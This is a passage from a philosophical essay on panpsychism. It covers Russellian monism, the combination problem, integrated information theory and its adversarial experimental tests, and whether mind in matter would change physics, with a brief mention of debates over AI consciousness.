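This argument assumes that we have to understand dispositions one at a time. Alexander Bird, who believes that the basic properties are dispositions, answers that the whole pattern of relations between dispositions can determine which one each is. Suppose that Ann phones Ben, Ben phones Carl, Carl phones Ben, and there are no other calls. We can tell the three apart without their names, because Ben gets calls from two people, Carl from one, and Ann from nobody. But the pattern has to be asymmetrical enough. If there were only Ann and Ben, and they phoned each other, we couldn't tell them apart without their names.

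A full enough list of dispositions distinguishes positive from negative charge, although the two look like Ann and Ben at first. Like charges repel and unlike charges attract, and this would stay true if we swapped positive and negative everywhere. But in the 1960s physicists found that an unstable particle, the long-lived neutral kaon, decays slightly more often into a positron, the electron's positive counterpart, than into an electron.

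Bird's reply therefore answers the regress argument, at least if that argument is that nobody could say what each disposition is. Many people will still feel that matter must have some nature beyond its dispositions.

Ontic structural realists deny even that. In their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*, James Ladyman and Don Ross argue that structure is all there is, and that there are no underlying things with natures of their own. Structural realists of all kinds point out that the equations of science often survive when scientists change their minds about what the equations describe. In the 1820s the French physicist Augustin Fresnel derived equations for how much light a glass surface reflects. He thought light was a vibration in an elastic ether. Later physicists gave up the ether but kept his equations. This suggests that scientists are best at discovering structure, which a panpsychist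 can accept, but it doesn't show that there is nothing else.

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman found a serious difficulty in Russell's account. If we claim only that some things stand in relations with a certain structure, we have claimed almost nothing, because such relations can be found among any large enough collection of things. For example, if we take a teapot, the moon and Julius Caesar, the list of pairs teapot–moon, moon–Caesar and Caesar–moon has exactly the structure of the phone calls. Structural realists can answer that they mean real physical relations, such as attraction, and not arbitrary lists. But then something, not necessarily experience, must make attraction more than a list, and a description of structure alone leaves it out.

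The philosopher John Heil proposed another way to fill the gap. In *Rest in Peace John Heil*, a November obituary, Goff (2026) explains that Heil took each quality to be identical with a power. A ball's roundness, for example, is a quality, and it is also the ball's power to roll, so there is no need for another property hidden behind that power. If Heil was right, an electron's charge is both a quality and a power, and physicists have been studying that quality all along, though only through its effects.

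Heil's view gives the electron a nature without a hidden layer, and it seems the best answer for a physicalist who is uneasy about pure dispositions. Its drawback is that nobody has any idea what sort of quality charge would be, whereas we can see roundness. Heil had no sympathy for panpsychism. Goff has accepted elsewhere that physicalists can believe in natures beyond what physics reveals, as long as they don't tailor them to explain consciousness. One old candidate is Locke's solidity, which keeps two bodies from moving into the same place. So even if something must play the roles, we still need a reason to think that it is experience.

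### Veit and Goff on knowing from the inside

Panpsychists find this reason in our knowledge of our own minds. In February 2026 the philosopher Walter Veit published *Will Science Ever Explain Consciousness?*, a reply to Goff, who answered in the comments. Veit reports that they argued for five days with no real winner.

Goff raised his example of the blind neuroscientist and the experience of seeing red. Veit replied that she could still learn something about the experience by studying the physical processes. He thought bat researchers, such as the zoologist Donald Griffin, understand much better than most of us what it is like to be a bat. Goff agreed that the neuroscientist could learn a great deal about the structure of colour experience, but asked whether she would know the quality of red.

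Veit also posed a dilemma for panpsychists. Scientists explain lightning as an electrical discharge. If this explanation fails because it leaves out the intrinsic nature of charge, then science fails to explain everything else too, and consciousness is not a special case. If it succeeds, then scientists can sometimes discover what a thing fundamentally is by studying what it does.

Goff can accept the first option, since he already believes that physics leaves out intrinsic natures everywhere. He can add that for pain, unlike lightning, we have another source of information about what physics leaves out. This answer is consistent, but it means that the gap in physics does not by itself support panpsychism, and that the case for panpsychism depends on what we learn by having experiences.

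Lewtas (2014) argues in *Physicalism and the Intrinsic Nature of Consciousness* that consciousness has at least some intrinsic properties, while physical things, as physicalists must understand them, have none. Pain seems to have intrinsic properties, since a toothache hurts whether or not you compare it with anything. Colour is less clear, because much of what we know about red concerns its relations to other colours, such as being closer to orange than to blue. Many people feel sure that red would still have a character of its own if we ignored these relations, but it is very hard to say anything about that character.

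Introspection can also miss what an experience consists of. Someone may find the taste of a sauce simple, even though it combines sweet, sour, salty and bitter tastes. So a feeling that seems to have a plain nature of its own might be a complicated set of relations. Goff told Veit that he doesn't think introspection is infallible, but he needs it to be right that feelings have a nature of their own.

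Scale is another problem, because even if a toothache reveals the intrinsic nature of something, that thing is presumably a process in a vast number of brain cells. Nobody has been aware of the inner nature of a single electron in their own head. Introspection therefore gives us no direct knowledge of basic matter, even in our own brains.

### Is panpsychism the simplest guess?

Goff fills this gap with what he calls the simplicity argument. Philosophy Now's *Galileo's Error by Philip Goff* reports his reasoning that it is simpler to suppose that matter has one kind of intrinsic nature than two. Goff compares this to physicists' choice between Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory. Lorentz's theory made the same predictions and was closer to common sense, but physicists preferred Einstein's because it was simpler.

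The comparison is weak because both of those theories were complete enough to predict measurements, whereas panpsychists have so far said very little about what matter is like inside. An electron has a charge of −1 and an up quark +⅔, so if charge is a form of experience, the two presumably have different experiences. Nobody can say what the difference is or how it depends on the charges. The hypothesis sounds simple partly because its supporters haven't explained this.

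Goff is also generalising from an unusual sample. Eddington later told a story about a scientist who fishes with a net of two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. We can know matter from the inside only where there is someone to know it, so we were bound to find experience there. We would have found it whether every particle had experience or only brains did, so finding it in our own case doesn't favour either hypothesis.

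Conscious Entities' *Simply Panpsychism* (2016) objects that if Goff cared only about simplicity, he should conclude that he has the only mind. The only intrinsic nature he knows is his own, and one mind is a simpler hypothesis than many. If Goff answered that other people have brains and behave like him, he would be attributing experience to them because they resemble him, and an electron is very unlike a brain.

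The post *panpsychism an interview and a critique* (2020), on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, makes a harsher complaint, calling one of Goff's arguments for panpsychism an argument from ignorance. That is not quite fair to the simplicity argument, because Goff does offer a positive reason, the one case he thinks he knows. But the reason is weak, and Feser, who shares many of Goff's doubts about Galileo's picture of matter, calls the step to panpsychism "a gigantic non sequitur". If physics leaves out what matter is in itself, the natural conclusion is that we don't know what that is, and that physics has not ruled out panpsychism.

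### Russellian monism

The most widely discussed version of these ideas is Russellian monism, which Chalmers named in 1997. It holds that physics describes only the structure of matter and how that structure changes, that matter also has properties that underlie the structure, and that these properties at least partly account for consciousness. Philosophers call the underlying properties quiddities, from the Latin for "what", or inscrutables, the term Alter and Coleman use in *Russellian Physicalism and Protophenomenal Properties*. Howell (2014) thinks it is unclear whether Russell ever held the view.

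In the panpsychist form of Russellian monism, the quiddities, or intrinsic properties of matter, are themselves experiences, though probably nothing like ours. In the panprotopsychist form, they yield experience only in combination. Some panprotopsychists, such as Sam Coleman, suppose that qualities like the red we see exist in matter without anyone experiencing them, and become conscious when they play the right part in an organism's workings.

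The theory is attractive because a single assumption, that quiddities exist, promises to explain both what has the structure we find in matter and how consciousness fits into the physical world. Whether quiddities would also let consciousness affect anything is a separate dispute. Amy Kind objects that the theory leaves open the main question, whether experience is fundamental, because it is fundamental in the panpsychist form but not in the other. Defenders reply that the theory offers a better framework for asking the question, a modest claim that seems fair.

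Of the four older philosophers, Leibniz comes closest to Russellian monism. He held that bodies as physics describes them are only relations, that something non-relational must underlie them, and that it is mind-like. But his monads do not act on one another, so on his view one electron would not repel another through its inner nature.

Spinoza would accept that a brain and a mind are one thing, but not that experience is the underlying nature of what physics describes. He thought that extension expresses the essence of substance just as fully as thought does. In his view, a complete physics would therefore describe what matter is, although it would leave out ideas.

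Bergson agreed that physicists leave something out, but he thought it was duration. He also denied that the qualities of matter are hidden from us, holding that we perceive some of them in the things themselves. His coloured but unperceived images resemble Coleman's unexperienced qualities. But he thought that minds came from the vital impetus, so he would not have wanted to build ours out of such qualities.

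Whitehead would have agreed that physics is an abstraction, and that what it leaves out is experience. But he denied that a thing has a nature apart from its relations. An actual occasion consists entirely of its prehensions of earlier occasions. In *Heaven Save Us from Metaphysics in Denial*, a comment on the quarrel between Veit and Goff, the Whiteheadian blogger footnotes2plato therefore contrasts a "process-relational" view with Goff's "substance-quality panpsychism".

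Whitehead thus agreed with the structural realists that reality is relational at every level, but he could also answer Newman's objection. On his theory, a real relation is more than a list of pairs because one occasion feels another. But he knew relations of this kind only from human experience, so, like Goff, he had to generalise from it to claim that they also hold between electrons.

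## Can many small minds make one, and which bodies have one?

Suppose electrons have some very simple kind of experience. A human body contains more than 10²⁸ of them, but a person eating breakfast has a single experience that includes both the taste of the toast and the sound of the radio. Panpsychists need to explain how the many small experiences relate to the one large one. William Seager named this the combination problem in 1995, and both sides generally agree it is the hardest problem panpsychists face.

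### A hundred feelings

William James gave the classic statement of the problem in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He argued that however closely a hundred feelings are packed together, each remains the feeling it always was, "shut in its own skin, windowless", and unaware of the others. If a feeling belonging to the whole group appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling. The first hundred might, by some curious law, be the signal for its creation, but nobody could deduce it from them. James also imagined twelve men who each learn one word of a sentence. Nobody is conscious of the whole sentence, however closely the men stand and however hard each thinks of his word.

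James had a more general reason for this. He thought nothing ever combines. He held that water is only hydrogen and oxygen atoms in a new position, and that its new properties are the atoms' effects on other things, such as our senses. Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, finds this easy to reject, because most philosophers think molecules exist whether or not anything outside them responds. But the twelve men are puzzling even for someone who believes in molecules. We can work out what water will do from the arrangement of its atoms, but knowing each man's thought does not let us derive a thought of the whole sentence.

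Chalmers divides the problem into three parts. The best-known is how several subjects, meaning beings that have experiences, could make up another subject.

Another part of the problem is how a few basic qualities could produce the many we experience. Physicists recognise only a few basic properties, so if these are forms of experience, as Goff believes, there should be only a few basic qualities. Yet people experience toothache, the smell of coffee and a great many shades of colour. A phone screen can make millions of shades from three colours of light, but nobody has shown how a few qualities could yield both a colour and a smell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several suggestions from panpsychists. Lewtas accepts an enormous number of basic qualities, one for each simple quality in human experience. The philosopher Luke Roelofs thinks there may be only a few, which we can't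 recognise because we experience them only in complicated mixtures.

The remaining part concerns structure, and Chalmers presents it as four claims that cannot all be true:

1. The experiences of particles have the same structure as the physics of particles.
2. The experiences of particles make up our experience.
3. The physics of particles makes up the physics of the brain.
4. Our experience has a different structure from the brain.

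A white wall looks smooth and continuous, for example, but the brain of the person looking at it consists of billions of separate cells. Daniel Stoljar replies that people confuse the structure of an experience with the structure of what it represents. That seems right about the wall, since an experience of something smooth need not itself be smooth, any more than the word "smooth" is. His reply is less helpful with the division of experience into sight, hearing and the other senses, because that division does seem to belong to the experience itself.

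### Two arguments that minds cannot combine

In 2009 Goff turned James's passage into an argument against the idea that our minds are made up of smaller ones:

1. For any group of subjects, whatever they experience, we can conceive of them existing without any further subject.
2. So we can conceive of a creature physically identical to you in which every particle feels something but nothing larger does.
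3. If we can conceive of such a creature, it is possible.
4. If it is possible, the experiences of your particles do not guarantee yours, and so do not make it up.

This is awkward for panpsychists because many of them use the same method to reject physicalism. They argue from ordinary zombies, which have no experience anywhere, that physical facts do not guarantee experience. They must either accept Goff's reasoning too, in which case giving experience to particles does not help explain ours, or lose one of their main reasons for rejecting physicalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this does not affect the argument from what physics leaves out.

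A panpsychist can answer that the two cases differ. We know fairly well what sort of facts physics contains, but almost nothing about what it is like to be an electron. Chalmers thinks that if we grasped such experiences, we might see how they lead to an experience of red. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Solutions to the Subject-Summing Problem* explains that appealing to ignorance is dangerous, because if our minds depend on something about matter that we don't understand, that unknown thing might produce them without feeling particles. Goff's argument therefore doesn't refute panpsychism, but it takes away much of the advantage that Nagel and Strawson claimed for the view.

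Sam Coleman argued in 2014 that combining subjects is incoherent, because a point of view excludes others. If one subject experiences only red and another experiences only blue, Coleman thinks having red *and nothing else* is essential to the first point of view, and having blue and nothing else to the second. A mind that contained both points of view would have to experience red alone and blue alone, which is a contradiction.

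Coleman's argument works only if "and nothing else" is part of what the subject feels. The seat of a chair can weigh only twenty pounds and still be part of a chair that weighs forty, because the limit applies to the seat and need not apply to the whole chair. Similarly, a subject might experience only red without experiencing the absence of blue. The argument is more convincing for human minds, since someone who took on all your experiences as well as their own would probably find that both sets had changed.

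### Minds that rule, inherit or fuse

Leibniz had no combination problem, because his dominant monad rules the others without containing them. But his monads cannot affect one another, so he needed a pre-established harmony to coordinate them. A panpsychist today might try to avoid the combination problem by saying that your mind belongs to a single particle in your brain. Chalmers points out that you would be in trouble if the particle disappeared, and that one quark seems unable to do everything a mind does. Other quarks are physically identical to it, so they would presumably have the same experiences as you.

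Whitehead accepted James's hundred-and-first feeling but denied that the other hundred are windowless. Each presiding occasion in an animal takes up what the cells have just felt and adds one new experience to the world. Griffin explains that a moment of your life inherits mainly from the moment before it, but that countless influences from the body also affect it, as hunger can interrupt a train of thought. A cell's feeling is already complete when the presiding occasion takes it up, so two subjects never have to be one subject at the same time, which also avoids Coleman's contradiction.

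But the presiding occasion is then an extra thing in the world. Chalmers calls views of this type emergent panpsychism. They escape the combination problem as dualism does, and they share dualism's difficulty in finding something for the mind to do. Whitehead's account also doesn't explain why the cells of a dog contribute to a presiding occasion when the cells of a cabbage do not.

Seager and Mørch propose that small minds fuse into a large one. In Seager's version the small minds stop existing and the conscious brain has no parts at all. In Mørch's version the brain keeps its parts, but after fusion they depend on the whole instead of the whole depending on them. Chalmers objects that if the small minds exist at the same time as the large one, the problem of how they combine returns. If they exist only beforehand, they cause the large mind but don't constitute it, so fusion is either another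 kind of emergence or a claim about physics. Particles can share one entangled quantum state, but he doubts that brains have the stable entanglement that fusion would need.

Fusion is also a bold claim about ordinary matter. A carbon atom from your toast can enter your brain in sugar and leave your body in your breath soon after. Seager would have to say that the atom did not exist as a separate thing in between, although chemists can track labelled atoms along this same route.

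### Minds made of minds

For Spinoza, a body made of many bodies has a corresponding idea made of many ideas. He needs no special law to produce minds, but he has to accept that there are a great many minds. Your heart, your brain and you would each have one. James could still ask why an idea made of other ideas should be a subject and not just a collection.

Roelofs has given the most detailed defence of combination in recent years. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, an office chair consists of a twenty-pound seat and a twenty-pound base. The chair and its parts together weigh forty pounds, not eighty, because the chair's weight just is the weight of its parts. Your experiences may likewise be the experiences of parts of your brain. If wholes always inherit experiences from their parts, Goff's creature with feeling particles and no larger mind is impossible after all.

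The comparison shows how a whole and its parts could share an experience, but it doesn't explain how separate experiences become unified. Suppose one person sees a flash while another hears a bang. By Roelofs's rule, the pair has both experiences, but nobody experiences the flash and the bang together, as someone watching fireworks does. In a blog post, *Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe*, Roelofs admits being unsure what would count as solving the problem.

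Barry Dainton and Gregory Miller supply the missing unity with a relation they call co-consciousness, which holds between two experiences when someone has them together. We know this relation from our own case, so it isn't just a label for something unknown. The difficulty is getting it to hold in the right places. Suppose it underlies some basic physical relation, such as distance or causation. If anything linked to a neighbour is also linked to that neighbour's neighbours, the whole universe becomes one subject. If not, Chalmers argues, each link could produce its own subject, and there would be far too many subjects.

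Cosmopsychists accept the first result, that the universe as a whole has experience. They need not say that it thinks, and Goff has suggested that its consciousness might be a mess. They don't have to build large minds out of small ones, but they do have to explain how a single mind could contain separate ones like yours and mine. Miri Albahari calls this the decombination problem. Goff's reasoning applies in reverse here, because we seem able to conceive of a conscious universe with nothing conscious inside it. *Panpsychism and Cosmopsychism*, a thesis by Khai Wager, concludes that the combination and decombination problems are almost identical. Cosmopsychism also makes it harder to understand why I am unaware of your experience, since it treats yours and mine as parts of a larger one.

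Each of these answers to how many minds make one either adds something new to nature or leaves the unity of experience unexplained. Whitehead's is probably the clearest about how the small minds contribute, but it requires an additional series of events in every animal.

### Integrated information theory

All of these views also need a rule for which collections of matter have a single experience. The most exact proposal is integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. It starts from six features that its supporters find in every experience. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) lists them: an experience exists, exists for itself, is specific, is unified, has definite limits, and has structure. The theory's supporters then look for physical systems with matching features.

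A simplified example shows how they measure unity. Suppose there are two lamps, each either on or off, and each lamp's next state copies the other's present state. Knowing both present states lets us predict both next states, which is two bits of information. But knowing only one lamp's present state tells us nothing about its own next state, so the two bits belong to the pair and not to either lamp. If each lamp copied its own state instead, we could predict everything by studying the lamps separately, and the pair would have no integrated information. The actual formula also takes into account past states and every way of dividing the system.

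Supporters of integrated information theory identify consciousness with integrated information, measured by a quantity called phi. A system is conscious only if it has more integrated information than any other system that overlaps with it. This rule, called exclusion, means your brain and half your brain cannot both be conscious. It also implies a kind of panpsychism. According to Barrett and colleagues, every bit of matter belongs to exactly one conscious patch, but most patches have almost no content and are "ontological dust".

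Exclusion gives a mind definite boundaries, which Whitehead and Roelofs find hard to do. But it has the odd consequence that if surgeons joined a small conscious network to a larger and more integrated one, the small network could lose its own experience even if nothing inside it had changed. The theory also doesn't explain why integrated information should feel like anything. Chalmers suggests treating the link between integrated information and experience as a basic law, which would make the theory another form of emergent panpsychism.

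### How the theory has fared

The theory's supporters cite experiments in which researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record the electrical response from the scalp. The response is varied and spreads widely in people who are awake, but in deep sleep or under anaesthesia it is more uniform and stays close to the site of the pulse. Researchers express this difference as a number, the perturbational complexity index, which doctors have used to assess patients with brain injuries. Melanie Boly, one of Tononi's collaborators, reports in *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* (2026) that the index is moving towards clinical use. Barrett and colleagues agree that these results support a link between consciousness and integration, but add that they fit rival theories too.

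A more direct test came in April 2025. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes while recording their brain activity. The rival theory, global neuronal workspace theory, holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex, at the front. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions and pass marks in advance, and neutral teams did the research.

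Tononi's side predicted that areas at the back of the brain would hold information about a picture for as long as it was visible, and would stay synchronised with one another throughout. Recordings made inside the skull supported the first prediction, since a computer could use them to tell faces from objects with over 95 per cent accuracy for roughly as long as the picture lasted. But the researchers did not find the lasting synchronisation. The rival theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture disappeared, and this was mostly missing. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 review, adds that weak equipment can't explain its absence, because the same sites had responded strongly when the picture appeared.

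These results have little bearing on panpsychism. They concern where in the brain consciousness arises, and Ferrante and colleagues admit that theorists could revise the location and keep the mathematics. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to compare the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Another project, described in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness* (2025), examines whether inactive neurons contribute to experience. That would test a more distinctive claim, because on Tononi's theory they can.

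The mathematics also has serious problems. To calculate phi, one must predict a system's next state from its present state alone. At the scales scientists normally use to model the brain, the next state also depends on earlier ones, so the formula gives no definite answer. Barrett and colleagues conclude that nobody has computed phi for a real physical system and that the published measurements are only stand-ins for it. They also note that the formula needs discrete units and time steps, whereas the basic theories of physics describe continuous fields.

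In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large enough grid of inactive logic gates would have as much phi as you like. Barrett and colleagues reply that the grid would experience only an empty space that never changed. That makes the result less absurd, but it is still hard to believe that wiring up idle switches creates an experience. *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026) reports that the neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen argued in the journal *Neuron* in October 2026 that grand theories of consciousness have not proved useful.

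### A stone, a plant, a crowd and a brain

The table compares the four philosophers' rules with Tononi's. The last row gives only what his theory seems to imply, because nobody can do the calculation.

| | What makes one mind | Stone | Plant | Crowd | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinoza | Parts press together or keep a fixed relation of motion | One, very simple | One | Only if its members keep such a relation | One, with others inside it |
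| Leibniz | One monad dominates the body | None | One, with confused perceptions | None | One for the whole animal |
| Bergson | A living body can delay its response and draw on its past | None | One, but asleep | None | One for the person, not made by the brain |
| Whitehead | A series of occasions presides over the rest | None | Probably none, though its cells feel | None | One, besides those of the cells |
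| Integrated information | More integration than in any overlapping system | Probably none | Unknown | None, if each brain is more integrated | One, which replaces those of its cells |

Everyone except Spinoza denies that a stone has a mind of its own. Their agreement is weak evidence that it lacks one, because they all wanted to separate organisms from heaps. Leibniz and Whitehead also give no independent way to find out whether something has a dominant monad or a presiding occasion. We have to judge from its behaviour, so requiring one adds little to what we already thought about which bodies have minds.

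Plants show how hard it is to tell which bodies have minds. Whitehead saw some reason to attribute dim feelings to a plant because it grows down towards damp earth and up towards light. But he thought a plant lacked central direction, so the feelings presumably belong to its cells. A Venus flytrap usually closes only if something touches its hairs twice within about twenty seconds. It delays its response and keeps a trace of the past, as Bergson's rule requires, but electrical and chemical signals explain how it does so. Nobody knows whether those signals are integrated enough to meet Tononi's criterion.

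By each rule, a crowd has no mind of its own, but the reasons differ. Leibniz would say that people marching in step are still many, and Whitehead that no occasion in the crowd brings together what its members feel. On Tononi's theory, the answer depends on whether the group is more integrated than any one of its members. If engineers could connect people's brains closely enough to achieve this, a single mind would replace the individual ones.

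The brain gives the best chance of telling the rules apart. In the 1960s Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga tested patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. When a word appeared on the left, where only the right half of the brain received it, a patient might say he had seen nothing while his left hand picked out the object the word named. Researchers still disagree about whether such patients have two minds. If they do, Leibniz has a problem. A monad cannot divide, so he would have to say that a second monad had become dominant in one half. Whitehead can allow a second presiding series. Tononi's theory implies two minds if each half is now more integrated than the two together.

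Leibniz also applied his rule to machines. In the *New System of Nature* (1695), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that the true unity each of us calls "I" could not occur in an artificial machine. A panpsychist can agree that the particles in a computer feel something and still doubt that the computer does. Seth, Block and Tononi recently argued in *Nature* that silicon-based AI is unlikely to be conscious however intelligent it becomes. Fleming's *Unconscious by default?* (2026) objects that they separate the two too sharply, by counting anything a system does as intelligence. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) includes panpsychism in its survey of positions, but sets metaphysics aside and asks which kinds of organisation go with experience. Its illustrative estimates for current language models run from below 0.01 to about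 0.8, depending mostly on which theories one trusts and how one reads the evidence. It also takes up Chalmers's question of how many subjects one AI system would support, since the candidates include the model, each piece of hardware running it and each conversation.

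## Would mind in matter change how matter behaves?

Spinoza and Leibniz thought that physical causes alone determine how bodies move. Most Russellian monists agree, and say that experience is what obeys the laws of physics and adds nothing to those laws. No measurement of how matter behaves is likely to refute such views, but critics suspect that they leave experience with no causal role.

In Bergson's and Whitehead's philosophies, mind affects matter in ways that physicists could in principle detect. Bergson held that life inserts some indeterminacy into matter. In a lecture on the soul and the body, he suggested that the will might create energy in an amount too small to measure but with enormous effects, like the spark that blows up a store of gunpowder. Whitehead thought that every occasion has a little spontaneity, which averages out in a stone but not in an animal. In *Science and the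 Modern World* (1925) he wrote that "an electron within a living body is different from an electron outside it". He thought the plan of the whole body, including its mental state, affects what the electron does.

Arithmetic supports Whitehead's claim that the choices of a stone's particles cancel out. If you toss 100 coins, the number of heads typically differs from 50 by about 5, which is 5 per cent of the tosses. With a million coins the typical difference is 500, or 0.05 per cent. A pebble contains roughly 10²⁴ particles, so even if each made a small, independent free choice, the choices would cancel to within a trillionth of the total and the pebble would fall as usual. In an animal, Whitehead thought, the choices are coordinated and add up. But then the animal's particles would depart together from what physicists predict, and that departure might be detectable.

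### Steering a particle

Descartes hoped that the soul could steer particles in the brain without changing their speed. Leibniz replied in section 80 of the *Monadology* that nature also conserves the total direction of motion. Suppose a particle of mass 1 is moving east at speed 3, and a soul turns it north at the same speed. Its mass times speed is still 3, as Descartes required, and its living force (mass times speed squared) is still 9. But its eastward momentum has fallen from 3 to 0, and its northward momentum has risen from 0 to 3. When a billiard ball turns like this, whatever it hit recoils and keeps the total momentum unchanged, but a soul has no mass and so cannot recoil.

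Leibniz thought that if Descartes had known this law, he would have arrived at pre-established harmony. But a soul could turn two particles at once without breaking the law. If two equal particles are moving apart at the same speed, their momenta cancel, and they still cancel if the soul turns both through the same angle. Leibniz's appeal to conservation is circular in the same way that critics say modern ones are.

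### Carroll's argument from known physics

In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, Carroll (2021) makes a stronger case, because physicists now have equations for everything that ordinary matter does. In what he calls the Core Theory, the world consists of fields, which have a value at every point of space and time, and particles are small vibrations in these fields. People are made of electrons, protons and neutrons, and the protons and neutrons are made of quarks and gluons. These particles affect one another through gravity, electromagnetism and the nuclear forces.

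The Core Theory leaves out dark matter, fails near black holes, and may rest on something more fundamental. Carroll claims only that it is accurate where gravity is weak and particles exchange less than a certain amount of energy. Experiments have confirmed it up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while chemical reactions in living things involve less than 10². For the theory to fail inside a brain, physicists would have to be wrong about its range by a factor of a billion. Unknown particles may exist, but experiments would have detected any that affected atoms strongly enough to matter in a brain.

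Carroll argues that an electron obeys the same equations in a rock as in a brain, which Whitehead denied. He reasons that fields interact only where they meet, so an electron responds only to the other fields at its own location. He is answering the suggestion that new laws might apply to large, complicated systems, since a brain has about 10²⁷ particles and physicists usually collide only a few at a time. A brain also isn't crowded by the standards of particle physics. If you divided it into cubes about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ centimetres across, a standard length for an electron, fewer than one in 100,000 would contain a particle.

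Carroll therefore gives panpsychists a choice. They can say that mental properties change the equations, perhaps by altering an electron's mass or the chances of a quantum event. He admits that existing data can't exclude this, but he wants to see the new equations and to know how energy would stay constant if masses kept changing. Electrons also can't have extra mental states without changing the measured rates at which particles scatter off one another. Physicists calculate these rates by adding up contributions from every state a particle can be in. An electron has two spin states, and if it could also be happy or sad, it would have four.

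Panpsychists can instead say that mental properties have no effect on how matter behaves. In that case, a physically identical world without experience would contain a zombie Goff who wrote the same book about consciousness, word for word. Carroll thinks that such properties cannot explain consciousness as we know it, because they have no effect on what people say about their feelings.

The first half of this argument is strong, although it extrapolates from colliders to brains. The second half is weaker. Carroll considers a chain in which a physical state fixes a mental state, which leads to behaviour, and says we might as well leave out the mental state. We can leave it out if we only want to predict behaviour, but it could still be a cause. If one domino knocks over a second, which knocks over a third, we can predict that the third will fall without mentioning the second, even though the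 second knocks it over. *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics* (Simpson, 2024) also denies that mental properties must change the known laws. It suggests that the universe as a whole has goals, and that these explain why nature is orderly at all.

Views that don't change the physics are hard to test, as Kleiner and Hartmann (2021) explain in *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*. If a volunteer presses a button to report seeing a face, a computer stores the report as a pattern of magnetised spots on a disk, which is a physical event. Two theories that make no change to physical events must predict the same pattern, so no experiment can separate them. Kleiner and Hartmann conclude that causal closure is unscientific, but this goes too far. A theorist can accept closure and still be wrong about what brains do, as the 2025 test of integrated information theory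 showed. Their definition treats any theory that makes such a mistake as violating closure. Their point still applies to a physicalist and a Russellian panpsychist who agree about everything the brain does, because no experiment could settle whether its electrons feel anything.

### Does the feeling do the work?

Russellian monists reply to Carroll that experience carries out the physical role. If negative charge is a tendency to repel electrons, then on their view experience is what has this tendency, so removing the experience would also remove the thing that does the repelling.

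Howell (2014), in *The Russellian Monist's Problems with Mental Causation*, objects that how the experience feels still makes no difference. Suppose that in our world an experience of red underlies negative charge. In another world, green could underlie negative charge and red some other property, and physicists there would get the same results as ours. In a third world, either red or green could underlie negative charge, and red particles and green particles would behave alike. Howell argues that both kinds must repel electrons because of something they share, and they don't share a feel. He compares the feel to a brick's colour, which plays no part when the brick breaks a window.

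Howell considers the obvious answer that Barack Obama had the powers of a president even though Mitt Romney might have had them instead. He agrees, but says that simply being Obama did not give him those powers. In the same way, an experience may have physical effects, but not because of how it feels.

Alter and Coleman, in *Russellian Monism and Mental Causation*, reply that Howell's argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "possible". If he means only that the laws of nature could have been different, his other worlds show nothing about causes in this one. Striking a match makes it light, even if it wouldn't under different chemical laws. If he means that our actual laws allow red and green to change places, Russellian monists should deny it, because they count the laws that link experiences to physical roles among the laws of nature. The brick is different because our laws let a blue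 brick break a window just as well as a red one.

Alter and Coleman show that Howell has not proved that experience has no effects. But their answer makes the link between a feeling and its effects arbitrary. Under other laws, a feeling of delight might have made people snatch their hands from a fire, whereas most of us believe that pain makes us pull away *because* it hurts.

A Russellian monist could say that each feeling has its effects necessarily, whatever the laws of nature. Howell grants that this might answer his objection, but he thinks it removes the reason for adopting the theory. Russellian monists usually reject physicalism because we can conceive of a brain without experience. Yet we can also conceive of a feeling without its effects, which they would now be calling impossible. Alter and Coleman answer that Russellian monists need not think zombies are possible, only that zombies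 would be possible if matter lacked the hidden nature they propose. The two concede, though, that Russellian monists may have no special right to claim such necessary links.

### Pain and trying to avoid it

Mørch thinks that in at least one case we can't conceive of the link between cause and effect failing. In *Phenomenal Powers*, she defends the view that pain makes people try to avoid it because it feels bad. Someone may keep a hand in icy water to win a bet, but then another motive interferes. In *The Phenomenal Powers View and the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, she argues that if pain makes us do anything at all, and nothing interferes, we can't conceive of it making us seek more pain. By contrast, we can easily conceive of one billiard ball passing through another.

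Some people with brain damage say that a pinprick hurts, yet smile and leave their hand where it is. Mørch could answer that their pain no longer feels bad. That is plausible, but it brings her close to defining a bad feeling as one we try to avoid, and she insists that the link between bad feelings and avoidance is more than a definition.

Mørch's argument also covers only trying to act, not succeeding. A paralysed person may try to move and fail, and she accepts that we can conceive of anyone's efforts failing in this way. She expects a solution to treat physical properties as relations between experiences, so that an effort and the nerve activity that moves the arm would be parts of one process. But nobody has said what an electron tries to do, or which feeling could explain why the force between two electrons falls to a quarter when the distance between them doubles.

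Some philosophers have argued for panpsychism from the feeling of making things happen. Mørch (2019), in *The Argument for Panpsychism from Experience of Causation*, traces this reasoning to Leibniz, who thought that our clearest idea of active power comes from our own minds. William James said that if we take our own activity as a sample of what causation is, we would have to suppose that physical causes have an inner life too. Spinoza had said that a stone flying through the air would, if it were conscious, believe it moved by its own will, and Arthur Schopenhauer added that "the stone would be right".

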